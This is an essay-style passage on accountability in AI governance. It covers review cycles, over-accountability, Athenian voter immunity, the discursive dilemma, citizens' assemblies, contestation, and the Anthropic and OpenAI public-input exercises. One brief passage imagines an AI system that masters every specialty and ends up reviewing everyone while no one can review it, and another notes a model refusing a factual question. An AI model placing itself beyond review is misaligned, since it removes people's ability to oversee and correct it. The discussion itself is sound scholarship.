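An autocrat is a person who reviews everyone else, directly or indirectly, and whom nobody reviews. The second theorem is that an organisation has neither an autocrat nor an oligarchy exactly when every two members review each other, directly or indirectly. Bendor and Swistak regard this two-way accountability as the essence of democracy.

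The theorem can be tried on five parties involved in AI, treating each as a single member.

| Reviewer | Reviewed | How |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Legislature | Votes it out at elections |
| Legislature | Regulator | Holds hearings and sets its budget |
| Regulator | Auditor | Grants and withdraws its licence |
| Auditor | Developer | Examines its systems |
| Developer | Public | Suspends users who break its rules |

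These five arrows form a ring, so a cycle links every pair, and there is neither an autocrat nor an oligarchy. If the regulator stops licensing auditors, the auditor becomes an autocrat by the definition, because nobody reviews the auditor, while the auditor still reviews the developer directly and the other three through the developer.

In the next case, the developer chooses its auditor each year and judges its work. Everyone has a reviewer again, but the developer and the auditor have become an oligarchy. Together they review the other three directly or indirectly, since the developer reviews the public, which reviews the legislature, which reviews the regulator. Nobody outside the pair reviews either of them. Neither could be an oligarchy or an autocrat alone, because the other reviews it. If the regulator went back to licensing auditors, that change alone would end the oligarchy.

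If the developer and the auditor instead review only each other, they fail the first condition for an oligarchy. They also have no connection to the other three parties, so the theorem does not apply to the five together. Treated as an organisation of two, however, they pass the test because a cycle links them. A company could therefore look fully accountable simply because the diagram includes only the company and its auditor.

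The choice of boundary matters for foreigners too. The developer can suspend the accounts of its users abroad, but those users cannot vote for the legislature. If they are added to the original ring as a sixth member, the other five parties form an oligarchy over them that includes the entire domestic public. Bendor and Swistak deliberately set no limit on an oligarchy's size, since a majority can oppress people as well as a clique can. Grant and Keohane similarly warn that a democratic government's accountability to its own citizens can work against people in other countries.

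### What a cycle leaves out

A ring guarantees review in both directions, but one direction can be much weaker than the other. The developer can suspend a user's account immediately. To affect the developer, the user has to persuade other voters, wait for an election, and hope that the legislature presses the regulator, the regulator presses the auditor and the auditor finds the fault. If the voters, legislature, regulator and auditor each acted properly on half of the problems that reached them, the developer would have to deal with one problem in sixteen.

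Equal participation requires more than a ring of accountability because it concerns how much each person's voice counts. If the legislature gave one region ten times as many seats per voter as another, the ring would stay the same even though votes counted unequally. The developer's ability to hold the public to account is also narrow, since it can judge what people do with its products but not how they vote. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) notes that ordinary citizens are formally unaccountable for their votes.

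The arrows don't show whether a review has any consequences either. New York City's consumer department had the power to review employers under Local Law 144 but barely used it. In the example without licences, the auditor counts as an autocrat under the theorem even if all it can do is publish a report that the developer ignores. Bendor and Swistak acknowledge that some reviews are much rarer than others. Congress, for instance, can impeach Supreme Court justices but hardly ever does. Their theorem is best used to find people whom nobody reviews. Someone still has to check what each reviewer can see and what it can do in response.

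### Experts answering to amateurs

Closing the ring means some people must judge work they don't understand. Bendor and Swistak call this a Weberian tension, after the sociologist Max Weber, and define it as a review in which the reviewer lacks a specialty that the person reviewed has. They prove that an organisation where everyone has exactly one specialty can avoid such reviews only if everyone has the same one. The arrows connect everyone, so if there are two specialties, at least one arrow must join people with different specialties.

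In the five-party ring, suppose the developer knows machine learning, the auditor testing, the regulator law and the legislature politics, while the public has no specialty. Then four of the five reviews involve a tension, all except the developer's review of the public. Another of the theorems implies that any arrangement of these parties without an autocrat or an oligarchy has at least four such reviews.

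An autocrat could avoid the tension only by mastering every subordinate's specialties. Barack Obama, a lawyer, had to review the work of his energy secretary Steven Chu, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, and dictators have the same difficulty with their generals. An organisation with several separate kinds of expertise can sometimes avoid amateur review by letting the leading experts in each field run it together, but those experts then form an oligarchy. Bendor and Swistak therefore think critics are too hard on ill-informed voters, since almost everyone, including the people at the top, is an amateur in almost every complex field.

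They remark in passing that the specialists may now be AI agents, which could change one of their conclusions. They call it a fantasy that the head of a complex bureaucracy could master all its specialties, because a person needs about ten years to become expert in one. An AI system doesn't have that limit. If one did master every specialty in an organisation, it could review everybody without any Weberian tension. But nobody could review the system without creating that tension, so an organisation that insisted on expert review throughout would have made the system its autocrat. To avoid that, the organisation would have to accept some review by amateurs.

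Good information makes amateur review easier. Bendor and Swistak compare the director of a veterans' hospital, whose results are fairly easy to measure, with the Secretary of State, whose results are not. A legislator who knows no statistics can understand that a hiring tool selects women 0.7 times as often as men, but she has no such figure for a developer's safety procedures.

### When accountability rewards the wrong decision

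A badly informed forum may cause failures as well as miss them. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, argue that it can give a well-meaning official a reason to make the wrong decision, even if everyone behaves rationally. The forum knows less than the official about the likely results of each option and is unsure how competent or well-intentioned the official is. It therefore rewards whatever it expects a good official to do, which may be wrong in the case at hand.

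To see how this can happen, suppose that 70% of new AI models need restricting. Competent regulators always recognise which ones, so they restrict 70% of models. Incompetent regulators choose at random and restrict 50%. The legislature thinks its regulator is equally likely to be either, and it sees only the decision. After a restriction, it should raise its estimate that the regulator is competent from 50% to 58%. After a decision not to restrict, it should lower the estimate to 38%. A competent regulator who knows that a particular model is harmless will therefore look less competent if she leaves it unrestricted, and she may restrict it anyway if she wants to keep her job.

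Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering, which means choosing the popular policy despite believing that another is better. They describe four other distortions:

- **Posturing** is taking a bold risk when the conventional choice is probably better, as when a new regulator bans a product mainly to look decisive.
- **Persistence** is sticking to an earlier policy after the evidence has turned against it, because changing course would look like admitting a mistake.
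- **Populism** is harming an unpopular group or cause more than even the forum would think right.
- **Political correctness** is favouring a sympathetic group or cause more than the forum would think right.

Grant and Keohane similarly expected that, after fierce criticism of its big dams, the World Bank would hesitate to build another, even where one would do good.

One remedy is to reduce accountability for certain decisions, for example by giving the regulator a long fixed term or keeping some of her deliberations private. Another is to add an overseer, although Gersen and Stephenson warn that oversight can make the problem worse. Secrecy conflicts with auditability if nobody can see the regulator's reasoning, but an auditor could read it immediately and publish it later, when people know more about the results.

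Better evidence would also remove the regulator's reason to pander. If the legislature could learn from an audit whether each model had needed restricting, a correct decision of either kind would raise its estimate of her competence to 67%, and a wrong one would prove her incompetent, so she would do best by deciding correctly. Such evidence is easier to get about models she allowed, because people can see what harm they do. People may never find out that a model she restricted was harmless, so a regulator who is too cautious could go undetected for years.

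## When everyone decides, who answers for the decision?

The legislature in the last example can at least question its regulator and dismiss her. If a million people had voted on whether to restrict the AI model, the legislature could not question or dismiss the voters. The participation model recommends giving everyone affected an equal say, but the more widely people share a decision, the harder it can be to find anyone who must answer for it.

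### Voters who answer to nobody

The citizens of classical Athens (fifth and fourth centuries BC) held their officials to account unusually strictly. They questioned each official before he took office and reviewed his conduct when he left it. They could also prosecute a speaker for making an unlawful proposal in the assembly, with penalties as severe as death. Yet nobody could punish ordinary citizens for how they voted in the assembly or on the large juries that tried these cases. *The Idea of Accountable Office in Ancient Greece and Beyond* (Lane, 2019) quotes a juror in Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps* who boasts that nobody can call jurors to account and that no one else has such a power.

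In an interview with Andy Fitch, the political theorist Matthew Landauer describes a case from ancient Athens. In 406 BC Athenian generals won a sea battle at Arginusai, but a storm hampered the rescue of sailors from the sunken ships, and many drowned. A speaker named Callixeinus proposed that the assembly try the generals together, by a single vote. Another speaker objected that this was unconstitutional, and the crowd shouted him down. The assembly condemned six generals, who were put to death. When the Athenians later regretted the executions, they turned on Callixeinus, who died an outcast, but the citizens who had voted with him went unpunished.

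Landauer (2014), in *The Idiōtēs and the Tyrant*, examines how Athenians could justify this arrangement. One justification was that each juror was a private citizen, too weak to need the scrutiny that officials received. Landauer considers it tenuous because the jurors were very powerful together. Similarly, in an online vote about an AI model, one user among a million has almost no influence on the result, but the million together could decide what the model tells everyone else.

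*What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* treats citizens' unaccountability as part of what makes a government democratic. If an official could punish people for voting wrongly, that official would have the last word. The article is about "reflexive accountability", the idea that a people with nobody above it can still answer to itself.

Athenian practice suggests how people who decide together can each answer for the decision. In *As If They Could Be Brought to Account*, Abdel-Nour and Cook (2014) argue that the Athenians expected citizens to justify their votes to an imagined authority. They describe practices that exposed a citizen's decisions to the judgment of other citizens, the gods and an audience in his own mind. For example, at the trial of a woman named Neaira, the prosecutor Apollodorus asked the jurors what they would tell their wives, daughters and mothers if they acquitted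 her. These women could not vote, but a juror might still have to explain his vote to them at home.

This falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense. A juror could refuse to explain himself, or lie, and risk no more than an argument at home. The modern secret ballot makes lying easier, though it also protects voters from employers and officials who might punish them.

*Referendums, Initiatives, and Voters' Accountability* argues that voters have nothing to answer for, because they share in making law but don't hold the kind of special power that calls for accountability. An elected legislator acts for people who have no seat in the legislature, whereas every citizen can vote in a referendum. The article adds that anyone who rejects referendums because voters are unaccountable would have to reject elections too. The argument is convincing for people who have a vote, but less so for Neaira,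 or for someone harmed by an AI model whose users voted on its rules without her. Giving her a vote would help, but a general-purpose model keeps affecting new people, so some of them will always be without one.

The Athenian rules also show that voters' immunity need not extend to whoever put the question to them. A company that lets its users vote on a rule chooses the wording, the options and the information they receive. It can answer for those choices and for how it carries out the result. If it didn't, it could ask a loaded question and then cite the users' answer whenever anyone complained.

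### The discursive dilemma

Even if the company also asked its voters for their reasons and everyone replied honestly, the group might have no consistent reason for its decision. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002).

Imagine three people deciding whether a model should write a glowing restaurant review for a user who has never eaten there. They agree that it should refuse if, and only if, the review would probably mislead readers and that harm is serious enough to justify refusing. Asha thinks both conditions are met. Ben also expects the review to mislead readers but thinks the harm is too small to justify refusing. Carla thinks misleading readers would justify refusing, but that hardly anyone believes such reviews.

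| | Is harm likely? | Would such harm justify refusing? | Should the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the three vote only on the conclusion, the model writes the review. When the owner of a rival restaurant asks why, Ben can tell her that the harm is too small and Carla can tell her that harm is unlikely, but a majority of the group rejects each explanation.

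If they vote on the two premises instead, both pass, and the agreed rule requires the model to refuse. The group can then give the disappointed user a coherent explanation, but two of its three members think the refusal is wrong.

Voting on the premises therefore protects answerability but somewhat reduces equality. Everyone's vote still counts the same on each question, but a majority loses control of the outcome, and whoever frames the questions gains power. If Asha asked the group a single question, whether harm was both likely and serious enough, she would lose by two votes to one and the model would write the review. She wins by splitting the question in two. Ben can also get his way by pretending to think harm unlikely, in which case the group's official reasons would be consistent but false.

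Voting on the conclusion has the opposite drawback. The majority gets the outcome it wants, but nobody can defend that outcome in the group's name or tell from it what the model should do with the next request. Appeal courts face the same problem, and one response is for each judge to publish her own opinion. Ben and Carla could do the same, and the rival owner would at least know whom she disagreed with, but a million voters could not all explain their votes to her.

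Adding more voters does not remove the dilemma. If 60% of a million voters accept each premise, and their answers to the two questions are unrelated, only 36% accept both, so the conclusion fails even though each premise passes. With unrelated answers, the contradiction disappears only when support for each premise exceeds about 71%, because then more than half the voters accept both.

Nor would a cleverer way of counting remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that, for linked questions like these, no method can meet all of the following conditions:

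- It works for any combination of individually consistent opinions.
- It gives everyone's opinions equal weight.
- It treats every question in the same way, settling each from people's answers to that question alone.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

Voting on premises violates the third condition, because it derives the conclusion from the other answers instead of counting votes on it. Letting Asha decide everything would mean abandoning equal weight. If every answer required more than two-thirds support, these three people couldn't answer any of the questions, so something other than their votes would have to settle what the model does.

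A small group can do better by talking. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit describe a procedure in which members take a provisional vote, look for contradictions and reconsider. Carla might look up how many diners trust online reviews and change her mind about the likelihood of harm. The majority would then favour refusal as well as both premises. If she instead found that she had been right, the group would have to choose which of its judgements to abandon.

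That procedure works only if someone notices the contradiction, which is harder when the votes are months apart. Users might decide in March that fake reviews mislead people, in June that the model should refuse to help mislead people, and in September that it should write fake reviews. A developer could not follow all three decisions. *Accountability* (Waldron, 2014) describes a similar difficulty for an estate agent whose clients are a married couple who want different things. The couple eventually need a procedure for settling their disagreement, and the users would need one for reconciling their decisions.

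### Assemblies chosen by lot

An assembly chosen by lot is small enough for its members to discuss their reasons. Suppose a company let 200 randomly selected people decide whether its model should write fake reviews. Everyone would have had the same chance of being selected, and the 200 could spend several weekends hearing evidence and resolving contradictions.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if citizens' assemblies had decision-making power, everyone else would have no control over their members. Lafont and Urbinati's *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power* compares these members with elected politicians, who risk losing their seats if they ignore the public. Members chosen by lot have no seat to defend and no instructions to follow, so they are free to listen to outsiders or ignore them. Lafont and Urbinati call obeying such an assembly blind deference.

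Defenders often answer that people can trust the members because they are ordinary citizens like them. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, finds two faults in this. Suppose the assembly votes 120 to 80 to allow fake reviews. The 80 heard the same evidence as the 120, so an outsider cannot tell which side she would have joined. She could study the evidence herself, but then she would be relying on her own judgement, not the assembly's. The second fault is that deliberation is meant to change what members think, and the more it succeeds, the less their opinions resemble the public's. Lafont concludes that defenders cannot claim that an assembly both speaks for the people and knows better than they do.

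Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends legislatures chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). Under her proposal, citizens who were not selected could still put matters before the assembly, contribute through an online platform, and vote in referendums on central issues. In a symposium on the book, introduced by Jane Mansbridge, Landemore says that the whole system needs referendums to be legitimate.

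The political scientist Christopher Achen objects in the same symposium that assemblies are highly unrepresentative, because most people invited to join decline. In Iceland 80% refused, as did well over 90% in Canada and the Netherlands, and in some assemblies well-educated people's share of the membership was more than double their share of the population. Landemore answers that organisers can correct much of this with quotas, payment and childcare, and that elected parliaments are far less representative, since they contain too many wealthy, educated men.

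Her referendums meet Lafont's objection better than the members' resemblance to the public does, because people outside the assembly can reject what it proposes. But referendums also return the decision to voters, who answer to nobody. And an assembly that makes hundreds of detailed rules for an AI model could put only a few of them to a referendum.

People chosen by lot can still be held accountable. Athenians filled many offices by lot, and these officials underwent the same reviews as elected ones. An assembly on fake reviews could likewise be required to publish its reasons, answer questions in public and submit to checks for bribery. This would provide the information and discussion that Bovens requires. Consequences are harder to impose, because members who serve once do not face re-election, and the threat of punishment for an honest mistake would make even more people decline to serve.

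Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two French citizens' assemblies, adds in *The Oasis and the Mirage* that an assembly has a practical reason to explain itself, because its members have no claim to govern other than the public's consent. That is plausible for a public body whose decisions people can resist. But a company could adopt its assembly's rules even if no one outside found the assembly's reasons convincing.

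Lafont and Urbinati would instead have citizens' groups collect signatures for proposals, an assembly review and improve them, and parliaments or voters decide. Lafont also suggests that minorities could use an assembly's findings to challenge a settled majority. If a random sample of the public adopted the minority's view after studying the evidence, the majority would have a reason to reconsider.

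### Challenging a decision after it is made

Contestation gives people who took no part in a decision more direct control, because they can challenge it afterwards and somebody has to review it. Pettit developed the idea in *Republicanism* (1997) and later essays. He argues that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them arbitrarily, and that a majority can do so just as a king can. Elections let citizens write their laws, though only indirectly. Pettit wants citizens to be able to edit them too, by objecting to laws already made.

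Authors and editors guard against different mistakes. A government may overlook a policy that would serve interests everyone shares, and elections give politicians a reason to look for such policies. It may also adopt a policy that serves only some people while claiming to serve everyone. Voters are poor at correcting this when few people lose. Pettit therefore wants those people to be able to take their case to a court, ombudsman or similar body, which would judge the decision by its reasons, not its popularity. This is one reason he favours collective decisions based on premises, since the rival restaurant owner can challenge a reason only if the group has given one.

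In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) doubt that consultations and assemblies run by an AI company can be enough, because the company decides who takes part, which questions they discuss and whether to accept the answers. They set out three conditions for challenging AI companies effectively: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and challengers need some information from other sources than the company.

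Organising matters because most complaint procedures handle people one at a time. Suppose fake reviews cost each of a thousand restaurants £100 a year, and a legal challenge costs £20,000. No owner would bring the challenge alone, but together they could split the bill at £20 each. Cohen and Suzor suggest, among other things, letting groups negotiate with AI developers over the use of their members' data and enforce the resulting agreements.

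Cohen and Suzor's second condition calls for many bodies that check one another, with none able to dominate the rest. They cite OpenAI, where the board of the nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board did not give staff and investors clear, specific reasons, and it soon gave way under pressure from both. Cohen and Suzor argue that a body whose main power is to remove someone has little incentive to explain how it uses that power. They also want the people who check a company from inside to be protected from arbitrary dismissal. Twitter, for instance, dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed owners.

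The Australian scheme known as Robodebt shows that contestation can expose an automated system's errors, but slowly. The government calculated welfare debts automatically by averaging people's annual income, which often produced debts they did not owe. Cohen and Suzor credit the exposure of these errors to complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, a social media campaign, lawsuits, an ombudsman, parliamentary inquiries and finally a royal commission. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, but by then the scheme had been running nationally for more than three years and people had been paying such debts.

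### Whether an equal right to challenge is an equal say

Suppose everyone has the right to challenge an AI company's rules before an independent tribunal, but no one outside the company has the right to help write them. The company could make its model refuse to write fake reviews, or let the model write them with a visible label. If both rules protect readers well enough, the tribunal will uphold whichever one the company picks. The people affected can get bad rules struck out, but they have no say in choosing among acceptable ones and can't put new proposals on the agenda.

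Suppose the users of a voice assistant vote on every rule and nobody can challenge the results. If 2% of them are deaf, those users may lose every vote on whether to pay for captions, even though their votes count as much as anyone else's. A tribunal that required the majority to justify its decision would give them a protection that equal votes do not.

The right to challenge decisions is therefore a weaker substitute for an equal say in making rules, though it better protects people who keep losing votes. It gives people an equal part in reviewing decisions, not in making them. Some theorists would give review more weight. Ly, in *Answering to Us*, builds a theory of democracy on "equal accountability", the idea that citizens must be equally empowered to hold officials to account. An equal legal right is not enough to meet that standard. Cohen and Suzor report that technology companies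 pay more attention to groups that represent major sources of revenue, so advertisers and deaf users with identical rights of appeal could have very unequal power.

Contestation also moves the final decision to whoever hears the challenge. Pettit has proposed taking criminal sentencing away from politicians, who can exploit public anger after a terrible crime, and giving it to a commission that includes experts and representatives of the public. Lafont replies that this bypasses the citizens whose minds need changing. She thinks Europeans are safe from a return of the death penalty because most have settled their views on it. A commission's ruling, she argues, could leave the public as open to manipulation as before.

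A tribunal could suspend the vote on captions, publish the deaf users' case and the majority's reasons, and order a second vote instead of imposing its own decision. This would keep everyone's vote equal and oblige the majority to consider the objection, though it would delay the decision. The majority could still vote against captions again, so the tribunal would need the power to overturn decisions that threaten a basic right.

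## Public participation in setting and checking AI rules: what it has changed

Anthropic and OpenAI each asked about a thousand people how their models should behave, and then changed some of their rules. But neither company gave participants a right to an explanation or a way to object if it ignored their views.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants? | Anthropic and a nonprofit partner, through a survey company | OpenAI |
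| Who set the questions? | The organisers wrote 21 opening statements and participants added the rest | OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers that people ranked |
| What could the company ignore? | Everything | Everything |
| Did it have to explain what it rejected? | No, but it published its selection rule and some rejected statements | No, but it published some of its reasons |

### Collective Constitutional AI

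Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic employees compiled the version in use in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to write another.

The survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match them by race. According to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted confused and irrelevant statements. The filter improved the statements but excluded people whom AI may affect even though they don't follow news about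 it.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, which left 275 statements. It also removed some that training on a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Participants could therefore propose rules for the chatbot but not for Anthropic, such as a requirement that the company publish a yearly test of the chatbot's obedience.

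To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. They then took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

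Suppose one group had 800 members and the other 200, and everyone voted. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 85% of the small one would score 0.765 and be included, with 890 supporters. A statement supported by 95% and 70% would score 0.665 and be excluded, even though it had 900 supporters. The rule makes voters somewhat less equal in order to stop a large group from overriding a small one.

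The rule also leaves out the questions that divide people most. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and both failed. Participants also didn't rank the principles that passed, so the model had to settle any conflicts between them.

The researchers then trained two models, one with the public's constitution and one with Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. During training, a model writes two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Developers use many such choices to train a scoring model, then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

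The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The model trained on it showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

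On surveys of political opinion, however, the public's model resembled Americans slightly less than the other model did, whichever political group the researchers compared it with. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as principles about impartiality would encourage. This doesn't show that the training failed, since people who want a neutral chatbot may not want one that shares their views. The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, so participants could not have checked this either.

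One principle from the exercise reached Anthropic's products. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's technical description of its new models, reports that the company added a principle about understanding people with disabilities and being accessible to them. Most of the other principles dated from May 2023. Anthropic credited the new principle with reducing stereotyping but did not explain why it chose that one over the public's other principles, such as those on impartiality. The thousand participants had changed a widely used product, but those who cared most about impartiality had nowhere to take a complaint.

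In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits Anthropic staff, external reviewers and several Claude models, but no public panel. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that the document leaves Anthropic to decide, and that its thoroughness makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. But a detailed constitution also gives critics a standard to compare the company's conduct with, much as privacy notices did for the Federal Trade Commission even though hardly anyone had read them.

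### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec.

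OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks, because the model had earlier learned from data about human preferences and may have agreed with people partly by predicting what they like, whatever the Spec required. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

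A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The public had least influence over the rules that rank highest in the Spec, especially those that customers and users cannot override, because OpenAI was less willing to change them. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company declined to allow politically tailored content and erotica. OpenAI had some reason for caution, because participants had judged single answers without considering mass political persuasion or children's safety. But it had designed the exercise that way, and it did not go back to ask participants whether those risks would change their minds.

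OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood them. They had little chance to respond to one another, either. In a later post on the same study, OpenAI explains that participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but nobody else saw or rated those criteria. On Polis, by contrast, hundreds of people could support an idea that came from one participant.

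In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in methods like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". The 2025 exercise does not support a claim that broad, because OpenAI kept control at every stage. OpenAI did publish the participants' responses, as Anthropic had, so outside researchers can find strong preferences that the company disregarded. In Bovens's terms, publishing the responses provides some information, but the participants still had no right to question the company and could not impose consequences on it.

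### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

Both exercises belong on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. As Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain, it has eight rungs, which fall into three groups:

- **No participation.** On the lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" people and give them no influence.
- **Tokenism.** People are on the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, if they receive information, give opinions or sit on a committee whose advice officials may reject. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients and advocates, which objected to a fraud model that the city went on to test, had this kind of role.
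- **Citizen power.** In partnership, people share decisions with officials. Above it are delegated power, in which officials hand some decisions over, and citizen control, in which people run the whole programme.

Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted members of the public about AI rules. Anthropic's participants had more power within the exercise than OpenAI's, because their votes largely determined the public constitution, but Anthropic then treated that constitution as advice. Mushkani and colleagues report that AI developers rarely go beyond informing or consulting their users.

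The ladder measures people's power over a decision, which can vary independently of accountability. Members of an assembly chosen by lot would stand near the top if they had the final say, even if they answered to nobody. A tenant who had no part in designing a screening tool would stand at the bottom, but might still be able to sue the landlord.

Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation invites people to take part so that its decisions look legitimate, but keeps all the power. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, trace the problem to developers taking part voluntarily. People depend on a developer's goodwill, even when it listens, if it can exclude them at any moment and choose which of their suggestions count. Maas and Moreno Inglés say such participation lacks "teeth". The EU's AI Act does little to change this. Under its introductory text, providers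 should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and organisations using high-risk systems "could" do so.

They propose that the law require developers to bring an independent person, trained in involving the public, into the design process. This person would suggest whom to invite and check what the developer did with participants' views. The developer would have to publish what people told it and how it responded, and participants could challenge its account. An independent check of this kind would have forced Anthropic to explain why it adopted only one principle, but not to adopt a second.

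The charge of participation-washing is only partly fair to the two exercises. Both companies published their data and described the weaknesses of their methods in detail, which a company interested only in appearances would probably avoid. But a company can be sincere and still leave people with no power. Both exercises also gave the companies something to cite when critics ask who chose their models' values.

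### Where in development people take part

Projects outside the large AI companies sometimes give people more say. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing projects by why they involve people, which decisions are open to them, who takes part and in what form. Maas and Moreno Inglés draw on that work to argue that people often cannot refuse the system altogether. For instance, a patient might help choose the wording of a hospital chatbot's messages without anyone asking whether the hospital should have a chatbot.

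More recently, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects, mostly in public services, civic groups and humanitarian work. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model. Communities led or jointly designed many of the projects, which seems to contradict the finding that most participation is consultation. The difference is probably because Mushkani included only projects that documented a way for people to influence decisions. The map therefore cannot show how common such influence is. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and found that few projects had confirmation from several independent sources.

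*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that collective decisions arise throughout AI development. People may have views on whether to build a system, which data to collect, how to label them, which type of model to use, what to train it for and how it should behave in use. A few people at the developer usually make these choices. The paper proposes analysing each one with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

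This theory judges a procedure by whether it meets stated conditions. One common condition is that a proposal should never lose because more people support it. The rule for choosing the public constitution meets this condition, since an extra vote in favour can only raise a statement's score. But no number of votes could oblige Anthropic to put a principle into Claude. Testing the voting rule alone would not reveal this, so Bachmann and colleagues also want to examine how the finished system responds to people's preferences. They suggest that such tests could become part of audits. Auditors could then check whether public participation had made any difference, although regulators would still have to decide how much difference to require.

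A project in Montréal let residents judge the model that public participation had helped to shape. *The urban right to AI* describes how 30 community organisations spent two years helping to build a dataset for generating images of public spaces. The project derived six criteria from 634 concepts they suggested and collected 37,710 comparisons between images. Residents later compared the model trained on these choices with the original, preferring the new model in 700 judgements and the original in 300. The other 1,100 judgements, more than half the total, were neutral. The residents could use this result to dispute any claim that the new model plainly expressed the community's wishes, whereas Anthropic's participants had no comparable result to use.

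### Audits by users and lay people

People can also check an AI system without helping to make its rules. Such an audit often begins when a user notices something odd, tries variations and compares results with other people. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when the site automatically cropped photographs, it seemed to keep white faces in the preview more often than Black ones. They tested this by posting long images with one face at each end to see which would appear. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for bias before releasing it and found none. Its new tests, published in 2021, confirmed a modest bias in favor of white people over Black people and a larger one in favor of women over men, and the company stopped cropping most photographs automatically.

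Lay people may notice problems that experts don't think to test for. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) asked 17 people without technical training to examine a program that detects abusive comments. Each person rated a few comments, and the researchers' software predicted how that person would rate the rest and showed where the program was likely to disagree with them. The participants found faults that experts had already reported, and others that had received less attention. For example, the program missed veiled hatred and flagged slurs that the groups they once insulted now use about themselves. Members of these groups can recognise the second error immediately, but an expert who relies on a list of slurs might count it as a success.

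But users see only their own results and those that others share. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card had a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and announced in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The couples had good reason to ask for an explanation, but they could not compare thousands of similar applicants as the regulator did. Users can also miss a real bias, as rejected job candidates often do.

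RAI UK's *PHAWM* describes a British project, due to run until 2028, that is building tools and training to help people without a background in AI carry out audits. One of its cases is SPARRA, which covers about 80% of people in Scotland and estimates each month how likely each person is to need emergency hospital admission within a year. AI experts have already found bias in it, but patients and health workers find it harder to audit because the detailed dataset is not public.

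Expert auditors can often read such material if they promise to keep it confidential. METR, for instance, reviewed non-public evidence from Anthropic but had to let the company redact the resulting report. Twitter's users had made no such promise, so they could publish every image they tested. Other people can therefore repeat a lay audit more easily, though experts can examine a system in more depth. To combine the two approaches, patients might choose which groups to compare in SPARRA, and an analyst with access to the records could then run the comparison and publish the totals.

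Twitter's users could penalize the company only through publicity, which worked because the fault was embarrassing and easy to see. The Apple Card complaints led to an official investigation because a regulator had authority over the bank. Lay people who find a less striking fault in a system that no regulator examines may get no reply.

### Rules that affected people can invoke

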